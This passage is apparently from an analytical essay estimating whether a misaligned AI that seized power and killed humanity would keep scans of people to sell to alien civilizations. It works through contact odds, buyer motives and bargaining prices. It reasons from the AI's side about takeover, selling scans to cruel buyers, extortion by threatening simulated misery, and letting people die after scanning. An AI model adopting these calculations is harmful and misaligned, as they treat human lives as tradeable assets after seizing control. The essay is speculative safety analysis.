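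The number of hard steps is more open to challenge. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been none. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and modern humans. The main reason to think these steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

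Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons why we might see only one example. A successful group can keep a second from getting started by taking all the available food and space. It can also destroy the conditions it arose in, as photosynthesis did when it filled the air with oxygen that would have disrupted the chemistry of early life. Or the step may have happened several times, with only one group leaving descendants. *Paulinella*, a tiny amoeba with three known photosynthetic species, acquired photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that led to plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists would almost certainly not know that the step had happened twice.

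On this view, humans appeared late in the Earth's history because the environment wasn't suitable for them sooner. The proposal is plausible, but Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the older theory. They acknowledge that the five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart, as that theory predicts.

If these critics are right that there were fewer hard steps, the argument from earliness is much weaker. A planet that lasts a hundred times as long as the Earth would no longer be vastly more likely to produce a civilization. We would then have much less reason to expect most civilizations to come after us, and less need for a deadline to explain why we are here so early. But intelligent life would also be more common wherever life gets started, which makes neighbours more likely. It isn't obvious whether the case for grabby civilizations ends up weaker or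 stronger. The effect on the date of contact is clearer. With fewer hard steps, civilizations start at more widely spread times, so the model predicts larger territories and a longer wait before contact.

The cosmologist S. Jay Olson modeled expanding civilizations before Hanson's group did, without the hard-steps power law. Like Hanson's group, Olson estimated the expansion speed from the fact that we see no other civilizations and their overall frequency from the current date, but used a more detailed estimate of when civilizations appear. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), Olson's work puts the nearest expanding civilizations on the order of a billion light-years away. Hanson's figures imply a similar distance, so the typical distance doesn't seem to depend much on hard steps. Both estimates assume that expanding civilizations exist.

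*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) makes the more general objection that the grabby explanation is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere. If most regions are full, our empty one is unusual. The objection seems weak against the 40% to 50% estimate. When half of space is still empty, an empty region isn't rare, and a young civilization could only find itself in one. The mixture of full and empty space would also look the same everywhere over distances much larger than a single territory.

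### The same model with different anthropic assumptions

The Center on Long-Term Risk's replication of the grabby model is a more serious challenge because it doesn't assume that aliens exist. It starts from a wide range of possibilities, including universes where we are alone, and calculates how our existence, when we appeared and the lack of visible aliens should change their probabilities. It does so separately under SSA, which favours universes where our situation is typical, and SIA, which favours universes with more observers like us.

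The table gives the resulting chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, for three starting views of how common civilizations are. The middle view gives about even odds that fewer than one civilization would arise per observable universe. The last row gives a betting weight, rather than a probability, for a paperclip maximizer that follows anthropic decision theory and so chooses for all its copies.

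| Assumption | Civilizations common | Middle view | Civilizations rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, comparing us with civilizations that have not expanded | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, comparing us with all observers | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Choosing for all copies, valuing the total | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The SSA rows are surprising because Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The difference comes mostly from how the two analyses treat planets around long-lived stars. Hanson's group argues that if these planets are habitable, humans are early, and grabby civilizations explain why. The replication also considers the possibility that these planets aren't habitable, in which case humans aren't early and no explanation is needed.

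SSA favours this second possibility because a deadline alone would not make our star typical. Suppose that planets become habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill the universe at 20 billion. A planet around a long-lived star could then have 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as the Earth's habitable period. If this takes six hard steps, the planet's chance of producing one is about 700 times the Earth's. Most civilizations would therefore still arise around stars unlike ours. If planets around long-lived stars are rarely habitable, both our date and our star are typical.

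This is a good objection to treating earliness as strong evidence for grabby civilizations. It doesn't show that we are alone, because the result depends on the prior probability that long-lived planets are uninhabitable. Anyone certain that such planets can support advanced life should conclude, even under SSA, that the AI would probably have neighbours. Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim, so a planet must orbit close to one to be warm enough for life. At that distance, the same side of the planet may always face the star, and violent flares may hit it. Astronomers disagree about whether complex life could survive these conditions.

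Under SIA, habitability has little effect on the estimated chance that there is anyone to meet, and more searching wouldn't change that estimate much either. Olson found in 2020 that even if a search of the whole sky detected nothing, SIA's estimate of the density of expanding civilizations would fall by only about a factor of ten.

The anthropic assumption also affects the expected date of contact. In the replication's example given most weight under SIA, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise per observable universe, and light from one reaches the Earth in about 1.5 billion years. The agent choosing for all its copies gives more weight to universes in which it would control more. In the example it should bet on most heavily, about 150 grabby civilizations arise per observable universe, and the typical wait before seeing one is 20 billion years. This agent would still expect to meet neighbours,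 but only after gaining a large territory.

### A range for the chance of contact

Hanson's model assumes that grabby civilizations exist, so its figures can't supply P(contact), the first factor in the rule for keeping records. The estimate that "we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years" applies only if the universe is crowded. The chance that it is crowded has to come from estimates that allow for an empty universe.

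Under SIA, the chance of contact is close to 100% as long as travel between galaxies is practical. Under SSA, the replication gives a 5% to 36% chance that there are other civilizations in the observable universe. Its overall estimate is an approximately 85% chance that no grabby civilization will appear within the AI's reach. The remaining 15% chance of contact is within the SSA range. If SIA and SSA are equally likely to be right, the chance of contact is between 52% and 68%.

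This still assumes that the AI and its neighbours can travel between galaxies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a civilization able to travel between stars could probably also travel between galaxies. But nobody has built a machine that works for millions of years in empty space, and the frontier would have to keep moving for much longer. If we guess that the chance of sustained travel between galaxies is 80% to 100%, and treat the chance of contact without it as negligible, P(contact) is about 40% to 70%.

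P(contact) depends most on the choice between SSA and SIA. Someone certain of SIA should put it at 80% or more, while someone certain of SSA should put it somewhere between 4% and 36%. The next most important factor is whether planets around red dwarfs are habitable, which matters only to the extent that SSA is right. If we learned that those planets can support advanced life, the SSA estimate would rise from about 15% to more than 50%, and the combined estimate by roughly 15 percentage points or more.

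A misaligned AI may be much more certain than we are about how to reason about its own existence. If it has settled on one way, its estimate will be near one end of these figures, and 40% to 70% is an average over AIs that would disagree. The most pessimistic of these AIs would still put the chance only about 25 times lower than the most optimistic. That difference can change the decision when the expected payment is worth about as much as the resources needed to keep the records, but an AI with a 4% chance of finding customers still has a reason to keep records that take almost no resources to store.

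If contact happens, it will probably be in a crowded universe, because SIA accounts for almost nine tenths of the total chance of contact under the middle SSA estimate of 15%. A wait of one or two billion years is therefore a better guess than the tens of billions that would be typical if neighbours were few, and the AI would have to preserve the records for at least that long before it could sell them.

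## Estimating how many aliens would want humans

The AI can sell its human records only if someone in a civilization it meets wants them. Evidence about what aliens want is even scarcer than evidence about whether they exist. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that the subject deserves study but lists only a few relevant earlier pieces. Humans are also the only technological species anyone has observed. Any estimate of P(willing buyer), the second factor in the rule, therefore rests on guesses about motives and arguments about what evolution tends to produce.

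### Reasons to buy

Soares's friendly aliens would buy the records out of compassion for a destroyed species, but other aliens might want them for less kind reasons. Daily Maverick (2024) quotes the scientist Jared Diamond's warning that aliens might treat us as people have treated apes and unfamiliar humans, by dissecting us, enslaving us, putting us in museums or using us for medical research. A civilization with any of these aims might accept a good enough scan.

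Scientific curiosity doesn't require concern for people, so it could produce buyers even if compassion is very rare. Alien scientists may find it as hard as we do to estimate how often life starts, and human records would give them another complete history of life and intelligence. They might also study the people who built the AI to predict how it will behave as a neighbour, though the AI could refuse to sell anything that exposed its weaknesses.

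| Motive | What the buyer needs | What probably happens to the people recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Scans detailed enough to restore a mind | The buyer restores them and gives them somewhere to live |
| Scientific curiosity | Perhaps only genomes, texts and a few scans | Most stay in storage, and some may wake up in experiments |
| Collecting | Genuine records, as complete as possible | They stay in storage or live in an exhibit |
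| Use or harm | Scans that it can run | They work for the buyer or suffer for its satisfaction |

A misaligned AI would earn the same from a payment whatever the buyer's motive, so it would have no reason to turn away a cruel buyer. Because it can copy the scans, it could sell the same people to both a kind civilization and a cruel one.

Cruel buyers are hard to rule out. Soares guesses that aliens who are both capable of feeling and sadistic are fairly rare, but he notes that humans have been both. In a 2023 discussion between Soares and Christiano about kindness in AIs and aliens, another participant asked why a mind that gives a trillionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker beings wouldn't also give a trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. The question was about AIs, but it applies equally to alien buyers.

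Even a compassionate buyer might not give people the lives they would choose. In the same discussion, Soares said that if humans met a young alien species, they would probably teach it the meaning of friendship instead of granting its wishes. Aliens might be just as eager to improve us. Christiano thought this worry was overstated, because anyone whose help was plainly unwelcome would normally try something else.

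### Soares's guesses about aliens

In 2022, Soares published the fullest set of guesses about alien civilizations. He guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He gives little argument for this beyond a general sense that controlling such an AI is hard, but not so hard that most species fail. Some species may be more intelligent than humans or better at coordinating, and one with a hive mind would have no rivals to race against.

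He also estimates that if humanity never built a superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humanity, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humanity would keep its territory. AIs make up three eighths of the conquerors in these figures, close to the third he gives elsewhere.

If he is right, roughly a third of the AI's neighbours would also be misaligned AIs. They would be unlikely to buy human records out of pity, and some would have records of their own makers to sell. They could still buy out of curiosity, or to resell the records to buyers farther away.

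Soares thinks that most aliens would probably not be glad to meet us, that many would be grudging trade partners, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly. These categories describe how aliens would treat a living humanity that holds territory they could use. Stored records don't compete for territory, so aliens who would resent having us as neighbours might still accept records of us. The AI could also sell to a grudging trade partner, provided that partner wants the records.

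Soares is unsure whether most advanced aliens feel anything. He thinks consciousness is largely a coincidence of human evolutionary history, and that a species could develop science and technology without it. He puts the probability that many advanced species are sentient, rather than few, at 25% to 33%. He also gives about a 1 in 4 chance that his understanding of the subject contains a huge mistake. A civilization that feels nothing may see no reason to rescue beings that do, though it could still want the records for science.

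He describes his probabilities as very rough and off the cuff, and says he might revise them after a few more minutes' thought. He gives numbers only because they are more informative than words like "unlikely". They are useful only as a statement of what one well-informed person believes.

### Whether evolution produces concern for strangers

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so a creature that spends resources on unrelated strangers seems to need an explanation. *The Selfish Machine* argues that selection usually produces selfish and aggressive creatures, and that altruism evolves only under certain conditions, such as when animals help their relatives or trade favours.

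Humans met both conditions, and their concern spread further than the conditions required. Christiano summarises several reasons Yudkowsky has given for this. Our ancestors needed to exchange favours but weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what or who was related to whom. The people around them were usually allies, so being nice to whoever was nearby benefited them. They also understood other people by imagining themselves in the same position. A rough habit of kindness achieved most of what exact calculation would have, and people now extend it to foreigners and animals who will never repay them.

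Soares thinks this outcome depended on many accidents. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he grants that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making alliances easier, but lists other ways to get the same benefit. A creature could build a reputation for honesty, make its thoughts easy to read or merge completely with its allies. Even a species that came to share its partners' goals would have to settle how far to share them, how long to be patient and how to deal with cheats. A very different mind might settle these details in ways that humans wouldn't recognize as kindness.

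Empathy may depend on another accident. Soares finds it plausible that humans model themselves and other people with the same mental machinery, so imagining someone else's pain hurts. A mind with separate machinery for each might understand another creature's pain perfectly without feeling any. Finally, a mind that examines its own values may discard some of them. For example, if it is kind only to creatures it can see, it could resolve the inconsistency by becoming kind to everyone or by giving up kindness.

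*Niceness is unnatural* is mainly about AIs, and its argument is weaker for aliens because they, like humans, would have evolved, and many alien species would have needed allies. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to think that an alien species has perhaps a 5% chance of being kind, while an AI produced by machine learning has almost none. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the broader claim that most possible minds don't value the flourishing of minds unlike themselves. That may be true, but it is weak evidence about the aliens the AI might meet, because most possible minds never evolve anywhere.

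Christiano thinks 5% is too low. He measures kindness by the share of its resources a mind would spend helping weaker beings get what they want, and he believes humans would collectively spend more than a millionth. Natural selection has almost no effect on a share that small, because a creature that gives away a millionth of its resources leaves about as many descendants as one that gives nothing. Whether a species is this kind therefore depends mostly on the quirks of its mind, and a mind with many loosely connected desires has many chances for one of them to be kind.

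He also argues that a long list of historical accidents is weaker evidence that humans are unusually kind than a single accident would be. If ten separate features of human history each made people a little kinder, then another species will probably have its own set of features that did the same. The more separate influences there are, the more they average out. At least one participant in the discussion raised their estimate above 5% after reading this.

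Human kindness also avoids the problem that Carter found in using our own existence as evidence, because a completely selfish species could easily exist and wonder whether other species were selfish too. Our kindness is therefore evidence about other species, though only from a single case. In Soares's summary, Christiano starts from about a 50% chance that the next mind will also care a little, which arguments about accidents might lower to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

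Other animals would add to the evidence if they had evolved kindness separately. The World Economic Forum's *Why is it nice to be nice?* (2017) describes male fiddler crabs that fight over burrows without crushing each other and rattlesnakes that wrestle without biting. Crabs, snakes and humans are only distantly related, so restraint in fights has probably evolved many times. But a crab that holds back also avoids a more dangerous fight, whereas an alien buyer would be paying to help a powerless stranger. The article also says that bonobos help strangers without being asked. That is much closer to what a buyer would have to do, but bonobos are among our nearest relatives and may have inherited this tendency from an ancestor we share.

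Christiano's argument is the stronger one for very small amounts of kindness. It doesn't show that aliens would make real sacrifices for people they had never met, and he says he isn't arguing for that.

### Which aliens the AI would meet

By the time of contact, the AI's neighbours may have been civilized for a billion years, and their values may have changed a great deal. Robin Hanson and the anthropologist Jerome Barkow disagreed about this in Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014). Hanson thought that the environment where a species first evolved might explain its behaviour for a thousand years, but that later environments would matter much more over a million or a billion years. Barkow replied that evolution can be extremely slow, because a trait that works very well is under no pressure to change.

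Many of these neighbours may not be biological. The same Daily Maverick article cites the astronomer Martin Rees's view that very advanced aliens would probably be artificial minds. If their makers built them successfully, these minds might preserve the original species' values indefinitely, including any concern for strangers. If their makers failed, the minds belong to the third that Soares excludes.

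The neighbours will also be a selected group, because the AI will mostly meet civilizations that chose to expand. Buhler (2023) argues in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* that values that encourage expansion should be more common among the civilizations that hold the most space. For example, a civilization that wants more of something can set out to settle the galaxies at once, while one that worries about causing suffering may first stop to consider whether and how to do so.

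This would make compassionate buyers rarer, but a pause to deliberate would shrink their territory only slightly on this timescale. Suppose two civilizations expand at the same speed, but one spends 10 million years deliberating first. After the other has been expanding for a billion years, the cautious one's territory has a radius 1% smaller and a volume 3% smaller. The effect is much larger if compassionate civilizations travel more slowly or decide that they shouldn't expand at all.

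### From goodwill to a purchase

A civilization could be generous to strangers and still refuse to buy human records. Christiano describes goodwill toward weak beings who are alive and want something. Leaving a living species alone often takes few resources, whereas a buyer of records has to give resources to the AI that killed the people in them. Some generous civilizations might refuse for that reason alone. Others might doubt that running a scan helps the person who died, and Soares reports that most people he meets doubt that such a copy would really be them.

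An alien can also be kind without favoring people who already exist. One participant in the 2023 discussion expected that, after enough reflection, he would stop favoring beings who already exist over better ones that could exist. An alien with this view could design happy minds of its own and would have no use for ours. Christiano doubted that many humans would reason this way, however long they thought about it.

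Humans would also compete with everything else a generous civilization could pay for, including its own members and the victims of other AIs. Soares raises this difficulty about a different group of possible benefactors, beings who might be simulating our world. He asks why they would direct their limited concern to us in particular when there are so many other things to care about.

On the other hand, Soares thinks a surviving humanity might buy such records, and that this could help the victims of misaligned AIs more efficiently than acausal trade would. A whole civilization also doesn't have to agree to a purchase. If its members control their own resources, one rich collector or a small charity could be enough, although it could spend only what it owned. A civilization run by a single artificial mind would have no such minority buyers unless that mind had varied goals.

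Suppose that two thirds of neighbours still act on values that evolved, that 5% to 50% of those are kind to strangers, and that 10% to 50% of the kind ones would pay for people like us. Then roughly 0.3% to 17% of neighbours would buy out of compassion. The share of kind neighbours who would pay is a pure guess. Curiosity and collecting could raise the total share of buyers well above 17%, while a strong preference for other causes could push it below 0.3%. A range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 covers most reasonable opinions.

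### Several neighbours

The AI would probably border about a dozen civilizations, and it needs only one of them to buy. If each of n neighbours has an independent probability p of being a buyer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten alien neighbours independently has a 1% chance of buying, the chance that at least one buys is about 10%. But if all ten have the same values, they will all buy or all refuse, and the chance stays at 1%.

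| Chance that any one neighbour would buy | At least one buyer among ten, if independent | At least one buyer among ten, if their values are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |

The truth is probably between the two columns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that evolution often produces buyers and a 90% chance that it never does. If it often does, each neighbour has a 10% chance of being a buyer. Each neighbour's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one buyer among ten neighbours is 6.5%.

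How strongly alien values are correlated depends on why species become kind. If kindness depends on accidents of history, as Soares believes, different species should have different histories and their values should be nearly independent. There could then be a reasonable chance that at least one species in a group is kind, even if any given species probably isn't. If each evolved neighbour has Yudkowsky's 5% chance of being kind, and a third of neighbours are misaligned AIs, the chance that at least one of ten neighbours is kind is 29%. If instead every advanced civilization faces the same pressures, or reasons its way to the same moral conclusions, meeting more of them raises the chance of finding a kind one much less.

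The AI could also reach customers beyond its border by selling through its neighbours. If each of a hundred potential customers had an independent 1% chance of buying, the probability of at least one buyer would rise to 63%. But each intermediary would want a share of the payment, and extra customers don't help if they all want the same things.

Not knowing how common buyers are has a similar effect to correlated values. Suppose the fraction of civilizations that would buy could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, with equal ratios equally likely, so that 0.1% to 1% is as likely as 1% to 10%. The average fraction is then 8%. If we knew it was 8%, ten independent neighbours would give a 57% chance of at least one buyer, but because we don't, the chance is only 36%. Much of the average comes from cases in which nearly half of all civilizations would buy, and in those cases fewer than ten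 neighbours would probably include a buyer.

About a third is therefore a reasonable middle estimate of P(willing buyer, given contact). The estimate drops to about 10% if 1 in 100 civilizations would buy, and rises to about 65% if 1 in 10 would. These figures include only buyers who would pay enough to matter to the AI. Far more civilizations might give up an asteroid for human records than would give up a star.

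## What a buyer might pay

A willing buyer might offer the AI anything from a single star to part of a galaxy. The price must fall between the least the AI would accept and the most the buyer would give. The AI's minimum is close to nothing, so the price depends almost entirely on the buyer.

### Splitting the gain

Suppose the AI would sell its human records for anything over 2 stars, and a buyer would give up to 10. Both sides gain at any price in between. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose one, which is to multiply the two sides' gains and pick the price that makes the result largest. At a price of p stars, the result is

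(p − 2) × (10 − p)

At a price of 9 stars, the AI gains 7 and the buyer gains 1, so the product of the two gains is 7. At 6 stars, each side gains 4 and the product is 16, the highest possible. If each side values every extra star as much as the last, Nash's rule gives the midpoint. Real bargainers often settle elsewhere, but the midpoint is a reasonable guess when nobody knows which side would hold out longer.

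The AI's minimum only has to cover what it gives up by selling, namely the small amount of energy needed to send a copy and any later sales that this one spoils. It doesn't include what the AI spent making the records. Suppose the AI spent the equivalent of 5 stars scanning everybody, and a buyer now offers 3. Turning the offer down won't bring back the 5 stars, so the AI should accept unless it expects a better offer. With a minimum of about zero and a buyer's maximum of 10 stars, the midpoint is 5.

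An AI therefore can't count on recovering its costs by charging more. Before it scans anybody, it has to predict the most buyers would pay, then decide whether half of that, or less, justifies the expense. It could try to improve its position by committing to a minimum price, but the buyer could also commit to a maximum.

### How much a stranger might spend

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend much more than a trillionth on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

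A trillionth is a much larger amount for a civilization that holds many galaxies. If a buyer has a million galaxies, which is within the range Hanson's model predicts, and each has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of its holdings is 100,000 stars. The human equivalent is $100 every year for as long as the economy lasts, which is a bigger commitment than a single donation.

Soares asks why simulators would spend their limited charity on us in particular. The same question applies equally to alien neighbours. A buyer would give up a star for human minds only if it valued them more than anything else it could do with that star, such as making giant gold obelisks, to use Soares's example.

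This exposes a weakness in Christiano's comparison, because his list contains causes that people already support. A list of causes that receive nothing would be much longer, and it would include gold obelisks for aliens. A cause usually receives $100 a year because at least one person among eight billion feels strongly about it. Humans would have some advantages over an obelisk, since they were real people whom the buyer could bring back, and the AI would have a strong reason to advertise them. But the objection is a good reason to think human records would get only a small part of whatever the buyer spends on others.

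Greenblatt gives a partial reply in Redwood Research's notes. He grants that nearly everyone able to pay for human survival may have better uses for their resources, but says a tiny fraction of them, each spending a reasonable share, could still be enough. The rule for keeping records already accounts for the unwilling majority in P(willing buyer), so the price only needs to reflect what willing buyers would pay. Soares's objection lowers that price less once we exclude civilizations that would rather spend their resources on something else.

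Soares also considered a related offer in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). Civilizations would insure each other, with those that survive the arrival of AI paying to rescue those that don't. He supposed that each survivor offers a millionth of its resources. If only 1 in 1,000 civilizations survives, and the AI demands 1,000 times more to cover distance, fees and competing offers, a trillionth is left to spend on the victims. He doubted the scheme would work even then, partly because the AI would compare it with every other available deal. A sale at the border avoids some of these deductions, since the buyer is already there and knows which species it is paying for.

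Human charity gives some idea of the total an alien civilization might spend on others. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research group Forethought, reports that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. That $50 billion is 500 million times Christiano's $100, and 1/2,000 of humanity's annual output. Most of it presumably goes to other humans, so it is a better guide to what a species spends on its own members than to what it would spend on other species.

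### Why satisfied buyers would pay most

The most a buyer would pay depends on what else it could do with the payment. A utility function describes how much someone values different amounts of resources. A buyer with resource-linear utility values each extra star as much as the last, while one with bounded utility values extra stars less and less, and the total value of its stars never rises above a ceiling.

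Suppose a civilization with a million galaxies would pay at most one star for human records. If it had ten million galaxies and valued the humans just as much, the most it would pay would depend on how it values its other resources.

| How the buyer values its own resources | Maximum with a million galaxies | Maximum with ten million galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Each star is worth as much as the last | 1 star | 1 star |
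| Each doubling is worth as much as the last | 1 star | 10 stars |
| Each doubling halves the distance to a ceiling | 1 star | 100 stars |

In the last row, a civilization with ten times the territory loses only a hundredth as much utility by giving up a star, so it would give up a hundred times as many. An extremely rich buyer with bounded utility could pay a huge price and be barely worse off.

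Such a buyer would be the ideal customer for an AI with resource-linear utility, because the buyer would lose little by giving up stars and the AI values each additional star as much as the last. Forethought describes a similar bargain between two groups of people. One would be content with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while the other wants as many happy beings as possible. If the second group takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Forethought expects much smaller gains when both sides value resources linearly, because neither can easily spare any stars.

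However, rich buyers with bounded utility may be rare. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that very wealthy people who have even one resource-linear goal will eventually spend most of their wealth on it, because their other goals are soon satisfied. It also predicts that easily satisfied people will end up with few resources, because they would be less willing to take big risks for big rewards and would trade away most of what they have to people who always want more. If alien civilizations develop the same way, the richest will also be the most reluctant to spend.

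Richer people don't seem to give away a larger share of their wealth either. *Convergence and Compromise* finds very little correlation between wealth and the share people give away, and suggests that it may even be negative within rich countries. The other Forethought article notes that preferences for spending a fixed share of resources on each kind of good, whatever it costs, can model human behaviour today. These preferences match the middle row of the table, where the maximum rises in proportion to wealth. If aliens resemble us in this way, it makes sense to estimate the price as a share of the buyer's holdings.

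### What lowers the price

Any buyer of the records could copy and resell them. If two sellers offer the same scans, each can undercut the other until the price is barely more than the cost of transmission. Copyright law protects sellers of books and films from this problem. The AI might get similar protection by contract, since *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that superintelligence will make iron-clad agreements possible. But a buyer could break such a contract deep inside its own territory, and the AI might not find out for a billion years.

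Distance may protect the AI from piracy better than contracts would. The largest territories in Hanson's model have a radius of about 1.5 billion light-years, so customers on opposite sides of one are about 3 billion light-years apart. A pirated copy would take at least 3 billion years to travel between them. The AI's own outposts would already be at both borders and could sell there first.

Compassionate buyers might also hold back, because if several civilizations want to see humans restored, each gets what it wants no matter who pays. Forethought calls such a benefit a moral public good. Ten neighbouring civilizations that would each give up to 10 stars could together offer 100, but each would prefer to let the other nine pay. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but the neighbours probably have no common government. Forethought hoped that advanced AI would let voluntary contracts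 solve it, but found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. Scientists and collectors are less likely to hold back because they want copies of their own.

A buyer may also not need the records at all, if happy minds of its own design would do just as well. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought this was the main obstacle to trade, because enough aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The reader gave only a 5% to 10% chance that trade with aliens, including acausal trade, would lead an AI to keep people around. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that buyers who simply want to do as much good as possible would pay a high price. It doesn't apply to buyers who want to rescue particular victims, or to scientists who want to know what happened on Earth.

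People might give aliens some of the records for free before the AI could sell them. *Plan E for AI Doom* proposes broadcasting a self-explanatory account of humanity to the stars before an AI can prevent it. The AI could stop later transmissions, but it could not overtake signals already travelling at the speed of light. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* suggests transmitting a large language model that represents humanity, so that aliens could talk to it.

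It isn't clear that such a broadcast would work, and nobody in the discussion under *Plan E for AI Doom* did a careful calculation. One commenter supposed that kind civilizations might build arrays of receivers as large as galaxies to listen for messages from dying species. The commenter asked several language models how much data humanity could send to such receivers with $10 million and two years of broadcasting. The answers varied wildly but were usually around 100 gigabytes. A second commenter consulted a language model and concluded that the broadcast would need a large portion of the world's power output and a known recipient.

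Even 100 gigabytes is only about 12 bytes for each person alive, or enough for roughly 130 uncompressed genomes. The first commenter thought this might convey what human minds and values are generally like but would not be enough to reconstruct any specific person. The AI would therefore lose some customers who are curious about humans in general, but few who want the originals. The broadcast might even help sales by advertising the originals.

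Finally, other extinct species would compete for the same charity. If Soares is right that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, a buyer with a dozen neighbours would border only about four AIs with records to sell. But the buyer may also have found many civilizations inside its own territory that never expanded, and it could help any survivors without paying an AI. Traders could bring in more records from farther away. Competition from other victims probably lowers the price less than the buyer's other uses for its resources do, though a kind civilization might have hundreds of species to help.

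### What raises the price

The AI would be the only source of most human records, so aliens who wanted them would have to trade with it. They could recreate a plausible human from a genome, but they would need the records to recreate a particular person who grew up in Lagos in the 1990s.

Rare objects can attract buyers who want them much more than richer people do. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector has a tiny fraction of the world's money but could probably acquire most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have the cash. Similarly, a small group of aliens with an intense interest in extinct species could outbid much richer neighbours who hardly care about them.

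The AI gains from having several buyers because it can sell each of them a copy of the records. Suppose three civilizations would pay at most 10, 6 and 2 stars. If the AI charges each buyer half its maximum, it collects 5, 3 and 1 stars, or 9 in total. If it instead auctions the records to a single buyer, the winner has to pay just over 6 stars to beat the second-highest bidder. An auction would earn more only if some buyer wanted to be the sole owner badly enough, and the AI would have trouble proving to that buyer that it had kept no copies.

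The two sides may also value the same resources differently. Forethought notes that some groups might care about particular places, or want stars with planets suitable for life, while others don't mind what they get. A buyer that lives on planets could pay with stars that have none. If a planetless star is worth a tenth as much to the buyer as a star with planets, but the AI values both equally, the most the buyer would pay is worth ten times as much to the AI when paid in planetless stars.

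The AI could also try extortion by threatening to run the scans in misery unless a compassionate civilization paid more. *Convergence and Compromise* treats threats as the main danger in a future where groups with different values bargain, because a threatened group may end up worse off than if the group threatening it had never existed. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could use powerless humans to make a threat, which he expects would probably be worse for them than death. Soares argues that advanced reasoners would refuse to give in, since anyone known to pay will receive more threats. If he is right, the AI would gain nothing from extortion and would be unwise to include it when estimating the price.

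### Whether buyers would refuse

An ordinary sale would also reward an AI that wiped out its makers, and an AI that expects such payment has one more reason to destroy the species that made it. Some generous civilizations might therefore refuse to buy records, just as some governments refuse to pay kidnappers.

An AI that seizes power would do so to control galaxies, so a payment worth a billionth of them would rarely affect that decision. But the payment could affect smaller choices, such as whether to leave people alive or only scan them. A sensible buyer would therefore set different prices for living people and for scans.

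Suppose the AI expects to meet a buyer, and that it costs the AI 1 star to scan people and 3 stars to keep them alive. If the buyer pays 5 stars for either records or living people, the AI gains 4 by scanning people and letting them die, but only 2 by keeping them alive. If the buyer pays 5 stars for living people and only 2 for records, the AI gains 2 by keeping people alive and 1 by scanning them, so it spares them. It would also spare them if the buyer refused to buy records.

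The policies differ when keeping people alive is expensive. If it costs the AI 10 stars, the AI won't do it for a payment of 5. A buyer that offers 2 stars for records will still get them, but one that refuses to buy records gets nothing, and the people are lost. A low price for records therefore works better than refusing to buy them, as long as it stays far enough below the price for living people. The buyer would also have to watch for an AI that created new people just to sell them.

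*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and avturchin, 2025) suggests a rule of this kind. It proposes sending a message that asks aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it treated its creators well, and promises that humanity will do the same for any AI the aliens build. The paper adds that the message would at least become part of the AI's training data, and might lead the AI to give more weight to the existence of evolved aliens. That may be the message's most useful effect, because the AI has to decide whether to scan people long before it can receive a reply. An alien policy can therefore influence the AI only if the AI correctly guesses the policy.

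Soares doubts that many aliens would refuse on principle to deal with an AI that had betrayed its makers. If he is wrong, the AI would have fewer buyers. With no refusals, the chance that at least one of ten neighbours would buy is about 36%. It falls to 25% if half of all would-be buyers refuse, each independently of the others, and to 7% if nine in ten do. Refusals would be worse for the people in the records than the lower chance of a sale alone, because compassionate civilizations are the most likely to refuse, leaving mainly buyers who were merely curious or who meant harm.

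### A range for the price

The price depends on how much of its holdings the buyer spends on weaker beings, the most it would pay for human records out of that spending, and how much of that maximum the AI can obtain. The following estimates assume that the buyer and the AI each hold a million galaxies, with 100 billion stars per galaxy.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the buyer's holdings spent on weaker beings | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
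| Share of that spending available for human records | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
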